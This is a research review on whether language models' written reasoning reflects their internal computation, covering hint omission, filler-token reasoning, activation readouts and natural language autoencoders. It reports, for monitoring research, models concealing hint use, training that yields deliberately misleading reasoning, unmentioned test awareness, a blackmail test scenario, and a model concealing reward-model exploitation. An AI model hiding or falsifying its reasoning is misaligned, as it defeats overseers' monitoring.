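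Anthropic also compared the reasoning that Claude wrote before answering with its internal activations. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its activations contained the intermediate step it had written, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number, which a reader could not tell from the text.

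### When the answer is settled

A model may also have settled on an answer long before its text reveals one. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at various points in their reasoning and tried to predict their final answers in three ways:

- A probe read the activations for all the text so far.
- A forced answer made the model choose an option immediately.
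- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and named the answer the model had reached, or reported that there was none yet.

On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, well before the monitor was. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe began with at least 90 per cent confidence in the final answer and never fell below that. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was confident of the answer from the first step, but the model went through all four options three times.

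On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and became more accurate as the text grew. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, where both improved at about the same rate. For GPT-OSS-120B, the benchmarks differed less, with values of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

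A forced answer is also an output, and on the easy questions it revealed the model's early choice about as well as the probe did, so the result is not simply a gap between outputs and internals. The monitor also had instructions to report what the text had settled, not to solve the question. DeepSeek-R1 got about 90 per cent of Young's MMLU questions right, so a reader who knew the subject could usually have predicted its answer before it wrote anything, but the text did not show that the model had already made its choice.

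Much of the hesitation in the model's text reflected real uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or expressed a sudden realisation about 45 times per thousand steps in ordinary responses, but only 20 times in those where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. In a question about Python, the model first favoured an answer that was right for an older version of the language. When it began writing about the difference between versions, the probe's prediction changed too. Across all the responses, however, the researchers found that neither such remarks nor changes in the probe's prediction consistently came first.

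In a family of models related to DeepSeek-R1, the probe could predict MMLU answers earlier in the largest model than in the smaller ones. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, its accuracy started near chance. This was probably because the questions were harder for the smaller models, since a large model may recall an answer that a small one has to work out.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, used only generated text to look for early commitment. They cut a chain of thought at nine points and let the model continue freely from each point eight times. They called the answer recoverable at the first point where enough continuations were correct, usually six out of eight. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this point came after 13 per cent of the text for the easiest problems and 63 per cent for the hardest. The table compares the averages for MATH-500 and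 GPQA Diamond.

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 27% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 25% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B, without thinking mode | 48% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking mode | 39% | 34% |

On GPQA Diamond, the answer became recoverable later for the first three models but earlier for the two without thinking mode. Difficulty within one kind of task therefore predicted this timing better than the choice of benchmark did.

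After 10 per cent of the text, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode could recover the answer to 70 per cent of the MATH-500 problems if it continued freely, but it got only 34 per cent right when forced to answer at once. One problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50 because each of the 50 pairs gives −1. All eight free continuations reached −50, but the forced answer was 50.

Wang and Zhu describe this as a gap between what a model knows and what it can say. But a model that continues freely can still work out the answer in the new text. Eight attempts from scratch did almost as well on MATH-500 as continuations from the 10 per cent point, which suggests that many of these problems were easy for the model. On GPQA Diamond, voting among attempts from scratch was 14 to 20 percentage points less accurate than the early-stopping method, so the partial reasoning mattered there.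 The experiment shows when a model can reliably finish a problem, which may be well before it has an answer.

### When a task is too hard to do without writing

Using a hint that names an answer takes almost no computation, so a model has little need to write about it. But a longer calculation can take more steps than fit into one forward pass, and the model then has to write down its intermediate results. According to this argument, omissions matter less for behaviour that requires complicated planning, because the plan has to appear in the text in some form.

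METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested the argument by making the hints harder to use. METR gave Claude and Qwen models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. In one clue, an email says that a donkey bit 3 inches off a piece of pasta and left 8, so the piece was 11 inches long, and a second email says to add 4, which gives 15. METR classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model, without writing out any reasoning, gave the clue's solution a probability of no more than 1 per cent.

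METR examined 21,272 runs with such clues. In only three did the chain of thought plausibly omit both the main steps and any mention of a clue. This standard is looser than the one in the hint experiments, which requires a mention of the clue. For example, if the clue is 7 + 8 × 2, a text that does the calculation but says the numbers came from a dream passes METR's test. The models often failed the stricter standard even on complex clues, which were difficult enough to force them to write out the calculation.

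METR also built a detector and gave it the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that did not. It still caught about 99 per cent when the clue was trivial and the reasoning often left it out. A correct answer to a very hard problem is suspicious without a convincing derivation. The detector would probably do worse on a question of taste or judgement, where a short argument for either side can look complete.

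Other experiments found a similar effect of difficulty. In *Unspoken Hints*, models often adopted a hint without mentioning it when the hint was a bare answer, but they frequently referred to hints in the form of an equation. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* compared how often models gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint with how often they gave the same answer when there was no hint. For simple hints, the first rate exceeded the second by between 3 percentage points (in two models) and 38 (in GPT-5.5). For complex hints, the difference was close to zero.

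The point at which a task requires writing varies by model and task, so testing one model doesn't establish it for another. It can also change as models improve. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that some recent models can already do additional calculation without writing any of its steps. Even when a task requires writing, a person may not be able to understand the text, because a model could write its intermediate results in words that mean little to a reader.

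A model may be able to interpret a cue without writing anything about it if the interpretation is easy enough. When Gema and colleagues gave models raw emails or browsing history from which to infer the user's views, the models were less likely to write that they had decided to suit the user than when they received a plain summary. This is the opposite of the pattern for mathematical clues. In a separate test of 11 models, all could identify the preference from the material alone more than 80 per cent of the time, so the inference was probably too easy to need writing out.

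Long written reasoning can also depend on a short unwritten judgement. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can nudge a model's choices as it reasons, while each step still looks plausible. It argues that these nudges could produce some harmful behaviour but not complex scheming, which would need more planning than they provide. A model could still, for example, suspect a test and behave better without mentioning the suspicion.

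## Experiments on reasoning with no written steps

Researchers test how much a model can work out without writing any steps by making it answer immediately. If it correctly answers a question that needs several steps, it either did those steps in its activations, remembered the answer, or guessed. A good experiment has to rule out memory and guessing.

### Combining two facts in one pass

A two-hop question requires a model to find one fact and use it to find another. An example is "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Mozart died?" Mozart died at 35, and element 35 is bromine. A model with a chain of thought can write down 35 and look up the element in a later pass. A model that must answer immediately has to recall 35 in one layer and have enough layers left to find bromine.

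*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes earlier work by Biran and colleagues on questions that require two facts. Biran and colleagues found that the model retrieves the first fact in early layers and the second in later ones. When they copied late activations back into an earlier layer, up to 66 per cent of the wrong answers became right. In those cases, the model evidently contained both facts but seems to have had too few layers left to retrieve the second.

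A model may answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might get this right because her name and "United States" often occur together in its training data, or because the United States is a common answer. They therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

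Balesni, Korbak and Evans, in *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing facts and fine-tuning models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. If a model learns that an invented woman's favourite composer is Mozart, and can then say without writing any steps that her favourite composer was born in Salzburg, it must have combined the two facts, because no text it learned from contains both. Models could answer questions like this, which combine an invented fact with a real one, but failed when both facts were invented. Balesni and colleagues warn that such failures may come from the artificial training, and say it is unclear how the ability changes with model size.

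### Filler that helps and filler that doesn't

Some models do better on such questions if meaningless text separates the question from the answer, though older models did not. In 2023 a Redwood Research experiment, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit from writing filler such as "a b c d e" before solving a problem. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that filler could match a chain of thought on certain artificial tasks, but the small transformers they used needed special training to benefit from it. They also warned against assuming that larger models would fail as the older ones had. By 2025 some large models were benefiting without special training. Brauer and colleagues cite tests in which counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18 to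 34 per cent.

Filler tokens, such as dots, give a transformer more positions to compute at, and later positions can use the results from earlier ones. Filler adds very little depth because, unlike written reasoning, it cannot carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. The next token after a dot is another dot whatever the model has computed. Filler should therefore help most with work that a model can do in parallel, such as recalling two numbers before adding them.

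In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda compared 13 models on nested arithmetic problems with five to seven operations and on multiplying two four-digit numbers. A shorter nested problem would be ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2, which is (4 − 1) × 2 = 6. Each model saw ten solved examples and then had to answer 1,000 problems per task without written reasoning, either directly or after the numbers from 1 to 100.

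| Model | Arithmetic, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% → 91.7% | 65.7% → 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% → 26.2% | 33.2% → 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100% |
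| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% → 12.6% | 31.5% → 35.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% → 16.0% | 99.3% → 99.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

A score near 50 per cent on 1,000 problems has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The last three models in the table showed no measurable gain on either task. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve. No open-weight model clearly improved on arithmetic, where all of them started below 35 per cent.

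Claude Opus 4.6's 30-point rise is probably inflated. When asked to produce the filler itself, the model wrote out reasoning in about 90 per cent of its responses, even though the prompt told it to answer immediately, and Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses. If the model tends to write out reasoning when a problem is hard, the remaining problems were easier than average. The standard error of the 91.7 per cent score implies that only about 80 of the 1,000 problems remained, compared with about 400 for the score without filler.

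Opus 4.5 wrote out reasoning in 61 per cent of responses and got 67.4 per cent of the rest right. When the researchers started its reply with "Answer:", a technique called prefilling, it almost never reasoned in writing and scored 57.0 per cent. The interfaces for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 do not allow prefilling, so the scores of all three may be biased by the exclusion of responses with written reasoning.

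The position of the filler affects the score more than whether the prompt mentions it. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's multiplication score by 8.9 points, but repeating it before the question raised the score by only 1.6. This fits the idea that the model computes at the filler positions, because a token cannot attend to later tokens, so filler placed before the question contains no information about it. Removing the sentence about the filler from the prompt made no difference.

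Baherwani and colleagues also tried 17 kinds of filler, including Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi, animal names, US states and dots. Almost all of them helped Opus 4.5. In Qwen3-235B, the kinds that hurt multiplication most when the prompt had no solved examples helped most when it had ten. Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score fell from 90.6 per cent to nearly zero with animal names, because the model stopped using the short answer format and produced very long outputs. Filler can therefore change how a model responds as well as how much it computes, and we can't distinguish these effects from a change in score alone.

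Filler even helped Opus 4.5 to follow a simple hidden instruction without making it worse at its main task.

### Attempts to train the ability

Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect in Qwen3-235B by training. Fine-tuning on examples with filler did not work. Under reinforcement learning on multiplication, the model generated its own filler and soon converged on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits, but these gave it almost no advantage over answering directly.

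They also tested whether the model would learn to hide work on one question inside its written reasoning about another. The model had to answer two questions in turn, and a monitor penalised any text about the second question in the reasoning for the first. The model learned to write empty reasoning for the first question. Deleting that text lowered its accuracy slightly, but replacing the text with one random token restored accuracy fully, so the text had contained no hidden work.

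In another experiment, the reward favoured reasoning that would lead a copy of the original model to the wrong answer. The trained model learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait", and continue with false reasoning to a wrong conclusion. It then gave the early answer as its final answer, so someone reading the full reasoning would have to know which part to believe.

Other training methods have been more successful with filler. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model can learn to use filler tokens as a workspace if they come in fixed blocks. Brauer and colleagues also cite a study in which pause tokens helped models that had them throughout their original training, but gave mixed results when researchers added them only during fine-tuning. The failures with Qwen3-235B therefore do not rule out training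 a model to use filler.

### Tungsten plus carbon

Dots are the same for every question, so a reader can't learn from them what steps come between question and answer. Brauer and colleagues looked for those steps in the activations of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their questions is "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The model has to recall 74 and 6 and add them to get 80.

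They used four tasks, each with an intermediate value that they knew. The table shows accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one fact | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Add two facts | Tungsten plus carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 35% |
| Find a letter | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
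| Solve linked equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 had an easier version of the equations. On questions like the tungsten one, filler turned 9 per cent of DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right, but it turned enough others from right to wrong that the net gain was small. Dots, ordered numbers and ordered letters worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled sequences helped less. As in Baherwani's tests, filler before the question did not help. A third model, Qwen 3 480B, gained slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

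Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, produced its own filler in 71 per cent of attempts when Brauer and colleagues told it not to reason in words. On those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7 per cent to 39.2 per cent with dots and to 45.8 per cent with counting.

The researchers read the filler positions with the logit lens, which Cywiński and colleagues also tried on models with secrets. It applies the model's final table of weights, W, to the residual stream at an earlier layer k and position t:

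scores = W · norm(hₖ,ₜ)

Here norm is the rescaling that the model always applies before W. The lens can work because each layer only adds to the stream, so a middle-layer vector has the same form as the final one. In a toy model with two entries in its stream and three tokens, the rows of W might be (1, 0) for "6", (0, 1) for "74" and (0.7, 0.7) for "80". Without the rescaling, a middle-layer vector of (0.2, 0.9) gives these tokens scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.77, so the lens shows "74". If later layers add (0.9, 0.1), the final scores are 1.1, 1.0 and 1.47, and the model answers "80".

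In DeepSeek V3 with ten dots, the first atomic number was easiest to read at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When the model was right, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it was wrong, both numbers were still present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts and failed to add them. A wrong answer of 79 would not show which step failed. Asking for each atomic number separately would show only that the model knew them, not that it had recalled them during the failed attempt.

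The layout of the computation also fits the idea that filler adds room but not depth. Brauer and colleagues compared three ways of solving the equations. One example starts from 50, doubles it to 100, subtracts 21 to get 79, doubles that to 158, and subtracts 29 to get 129. With no filler, these values appeared in order through the layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread across many filler dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The comparison rests on a visual average for one task, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that the model uses different algorithms.

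### Swapping the dots

Brauer and colleagues tested whether these values affect the answer by applying a form of activation patching to the model's KV cache. For every position and layer, the attention step calculates a key, which helps determine how relevant that position is to later ones, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. The cache stores both so that the program does not recalculate them.

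Suppose one prompt asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and another asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus 93, which is 167. The researchers would run the Mozart prompt but replace the keys and values at the dots with those from the tungsten prompt, leaving everything else, including the question, unchanged. If the model relies on those keys and values, 167 should become a more likely answer.

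Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the other prompt's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases, and in 22 per cent of those where, before the swap, it had been right on the other prompt and wrong on this one. In 409 pairs of equation problems, the other prompt's answer rose from 236th to 15th, and the model gave it 6.4 per cent of the time. More often the swap produced a third answer, as one would expect if the model also gets information from the question itself.

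The swap was just as specific for sums of two facts. The researchers paired prompts that shared one element, such as tungsten plus carbon and iron plus carbon, and used 50 dots, which take up 53 positions. Swapping all 53 positions moved the other prompt's answer up by 70 places. Swapping only the 12 where the lens most often found the first number moved it up by 65. Swapping the other 41 moved it up by only 12 and never changed the output to the other answer, so the effect came mainly from the positions the lens had identified.

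### Recovering the hidden values

An auditor would not know in advance which numbers to look for. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a method that uses only the activations at the filler positions:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers.
2. Subtract each token's average score across all examples, which removes tokens that are always prominent.
3. Add up the scores across positions and layers, and keep the 50 highest tokens.
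4. Give the list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about.

The judge saw neither the question nor the answer. One list began with the Chinese character for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93", with "5" and "Np" a little further down. Boron is element 5, and neptunium (Np) is element 93.

The table shows how often the top two tokens, or the judge's top two guesses, included the hidden value. For sums of two facts, both numbers had to be in the top two. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figures cover only questions the model answered correctly.

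| Task and model | Top two tokens | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

When the researchers gave the judge the list from a different question, it almost never named the right values, so it was not just guessing from the type of task. But part of its success on sums of two facts came from the element names in the list. After the researchers replaced the two true numbers in the list with random ones, the judge still found both in 39.2 per cent of DeepSeek V3's cases, presumably because it could infer the atomic number 5 from the word "boron". The elements' names are in the question, so finding them in the activations does not reveal a hidden step. The figures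 without a judge are a stricter test of whether the numbers themselves are readable.

The equations are the best evidence for the method because their variable names are nonsense, so the judge has no outside knowledge to use. The hidden value appears nowhere in the text, but the top two tokens included it 82.1 per cent of the time.

Because the tasks are simple, an observer who sees the question and a correct answer of 80 can also infer that the steps were probably 74 and 6, even though the dots add no information. A monitor would need the method more for a task that can be solved in several ways.

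The method recovers only what the model's final weight matrix can turn into tokens, so it misses anything the model might compute over filler in the attention patterns or in directions of the residual stream that this matrix ignores. A related tool, the Jacobian lens, gave much the same readings and would not remove this limit. A goal or an intention to deceive may also lack a token of its own, unlike a number or a city, and a judge would then have to infer it from related words. Brauer and colleagues did not test a model trained to conceal what it computes.

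### When the filler cannot see the question

The swaps show that filler can hold part of the calculation, but Baherwani and colleagues found a case where it apparently held none. They gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems with no solved examples and used a mask to stop the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 57.3% |
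| Counting filler | 60.9% |
| Counting filler that cannot attend to earlier text | 60.7% |

Nearly all of the gain remained even when the filler received no information from the question and so could not compute anything about it. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may have changed how attention is spread over the rest of the prompt, or moved the answer to a more favourable position.

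These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. The gain in the masking test was 3.6 points, while DeepSeek V3 gained 18 points on sums with one fact and 30 on equations. A small change in attention could explain the first gain more easily than the other two. Qwen3-235B may also use filler in more than one way. When the task was counting variables in code, a probe trained on the activations over filler made of animal names predicted the right answer with 70.0 per cent accuracy at layer 75, compared with 56.0 per cent without filler and 20 per cent by chance. That information could have come only from the problem. But Baherwani and colleagues did not show that the model uses it, and their masking tests were on multiplication.

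The swaps also don't measure how much of the improvement in accuracy in the models that Brauer and colleagues studied depends on sending the calculation through the dots. With filler present, DeepSeek V3's answer position takes less information directly from the question and more from the dots. At layer 40, the question's share of its attention falls from 15.8 per cent to between 3 and 4 per cent, and the dots receive between 13 and 18 per cent. A swap can therefore change the answer simply because the model has sent the calculation through the dots.

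The obvious next experiment is to apply the mask to DeepSeek V3 on the equations. If its accuracy fell from 61 per cent towards 31, the dots' contents would account for most of the gain. If it stayed near 61, the explanation would have to be more like the one for Qwen3-235B. Until someone does this, better scores with filler are by themselves weak evidence of hidden reasoning, and each case needs supporting evidence from inside the model.

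### Measuring unwritten reasoning in minutes

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues tried to summarize in one number what a model can do without a chain of thought. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. Prompts and output format restrictions prevented the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

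For each question, the researchers estimated how long a person would need with a calculator, paper and pencil. They then fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as questions get longer:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time, b sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the value of t at which the model is right half the time. The researchers call h the 50 per cent time horizon. If h is 3 minutes and b is 1, the model should get two-thirds of 90-second questions right, half of 3-minute questions and a third of 6-minute ones.

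GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about 3 minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95 per cent interval from 167 to 691 days. That range corresponds to yearly growth of about 4.5-fold to 1.4-fold. If the 373-day doubling time holds, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

For comparison, METR found that the time horizon of models using a chain of thought on software tasks doubled every 182 days. Ward and colleagues say the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most progress since then has come from written reasoning. That agrees with METR's finding that the leading models could not do long serial reasoning without writing out the steps.

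The human times are a weak point because the researchers had measurements for only some benchmarks and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for many others. As a check, they measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini needed in eight attempts. On that scale, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days. The trend was also roughly the same when they used only questions with measured human times.

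A model that solves a problem that takes a person three minutes also does not necessarily do three minutes of human-like reasoning. Some of the questions test recall, and a model may recall in a few layers something that a person has to work out. Other three-minute tasks may consist of many small steps that a model can do in parallel, or of one long chain of steps that must be done in order. The horizon averages over these differences, so it is a poor guide to performance on any particular kind of task.

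Ward and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound because models trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when forced to answer at once, and a model could also hide reasoning in text that looks innocent. The study measures what models can do without writing and does not show that they conceal anything. The researchers think 3 minutes might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but is probably too little for a complicated long-term plan.

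Their measurements stop at GPT-5.5, and evidence about later changes is less precise. In an OpenAI paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report that models reason better without a chain of thought when their original training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as the models become more intelligent, although they call their measures imperfect.

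OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has drawn attention because it is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once. Pachocki responded that the computational depth of current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). The article also summarises Raschka (2026), *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, which doubts that looping explains Astra's shorter chains of thought and attributes them instead to a better model making fewer mistakes and needing less text to correct them.

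If Pachocki's figure is right, depth probably explains only a small part of the growth that Ward and colleagues measured. At one doubling every 373 days, the horizon would have grown about eightfold in the three years after GPT-4's release in 2023. Most of that growth would have to come from models learning to do more within a similar number of steps.

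## What has been read inside production models

In 2026 Anthropic published two tools that put the activations of its Claude models into words. One writes a short description of an activation, and the other lists words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Readings of a production model's activations need support from interventions, a second method, or facts that anyone can check against the input, because nobody deliberately trained the behaviour into the model and so there is no known answer to compare the readings with.

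### Describing an activation in words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to pass its activations through text. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives one vector from the original model's residual stream and writes a few lines about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those lines and tries to rebuild the vector. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes data into a compact form and rebuilds them from it. Here the compact form is text, so the researchers call the pair a natural language autoencoder. They score it by the share of the variance it recovers:

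variance recovered = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original vector, ĥ the reconstruction, h̄ the average of all the vectors, and E an average over many texts. Always guessing the average vector scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The researchers' autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions lose 20% to 40% of the variance.

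The training rewards only good reconstruction, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs the text became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and added a penalty that helps keep the text readable. They then looked for a code in the finished system by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

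The verbalizer is itself a large language model, so it might infer something that the vector doesn't contain, even though it receives one vector instead of the whole conversation. Nobody can tell which part of the vector led to which phrase.

### Checking the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false details. To study these errors, the researchers ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out every checkable claim the descriptions made about the text, and judged how specific it was and whether the text supported it. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were related to the text.

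The researchers compared the descriptions at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several tokens were more likely to be true. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims made it worse on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The proportion of false claims stayed about the same throughout training while reconstruction improved, so good reconstruction does not show that the details of a description are right.

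These checks cover only claims about the text. A description may also include claims about the model's plans, such as a rhyme it is planning, which can't be checked against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one such claim in Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line is about a carrot and ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to mention a mouse, cheese and a house instead. They converted both versions into vectors with the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd. The description had therefore captured something that influences the rhyme, but the edit did not produce a clean alternative plan.

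### Signs of a test that the model did not mention

Developers want to know whether a model registers that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6 by obtaining descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript. They flagged a transcript if another language model judged that at least one of its descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judging model on 97 per cent.

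The table combines their figure for coding sessions at Anthropic with rates from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the work.

| Transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of programming problems | 26% |
| A safety test that gives the model a chance to take destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's own coding sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
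| Real conversations on claude.ai | Less than 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Both of the flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers treat roughly 4 per cent as background noise. The rate of flagged transcripts was above 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 evaluations they tried, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

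A SWE-bench transcript can be flagged when only one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so a flag doesn't mean that the model registered a test throughout. If every flagged transcript had only one such description, a rate of 26 per cent would mean that about 1 description in 200 mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates only to compare sets of transcripts.

They checked that such comparisons make sense by varying how much a situation should look like a test. Adding a vector that pushes the model's activations towards representing a test raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and pushing the other way lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to resemble real requests. For instance, a chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven,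 although several of the differences could be due to chance.

The method can miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested, even when the model has written it down. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. The model's text mentioned a test in more of these transcripts than the method's descriptions did. The method sampled only fifty tokens from a response several thousand tokens long, but its descriptions did not mention a test even at tokens next to the written suspicion.

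The experiment includes no output-level method for comparison, so it does not measure how much less the outputs reveal than the internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test might also work. They prefer the descriptions because a follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, and a deceptive model could lie in its reply. Someone who knows SWE-bench could recognise its problems from the prompt, but could not tell from the prompt alone whether the model had recognised them.

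### From a description to a cause

The descriptions have been most useful to Anthropic as a source of ideas to test. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the user had mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused the switch, because Russian already appeared in the descriptions at earlier tokens, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming answer and almost never any other foreign language.

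Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such data. An outsider could also have tried the champagne test, but could not have searched the training data.

Anthropic also tested the autoencoder on the model from the 2025 auditing game, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals that it does so. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to establish that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Agents without it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

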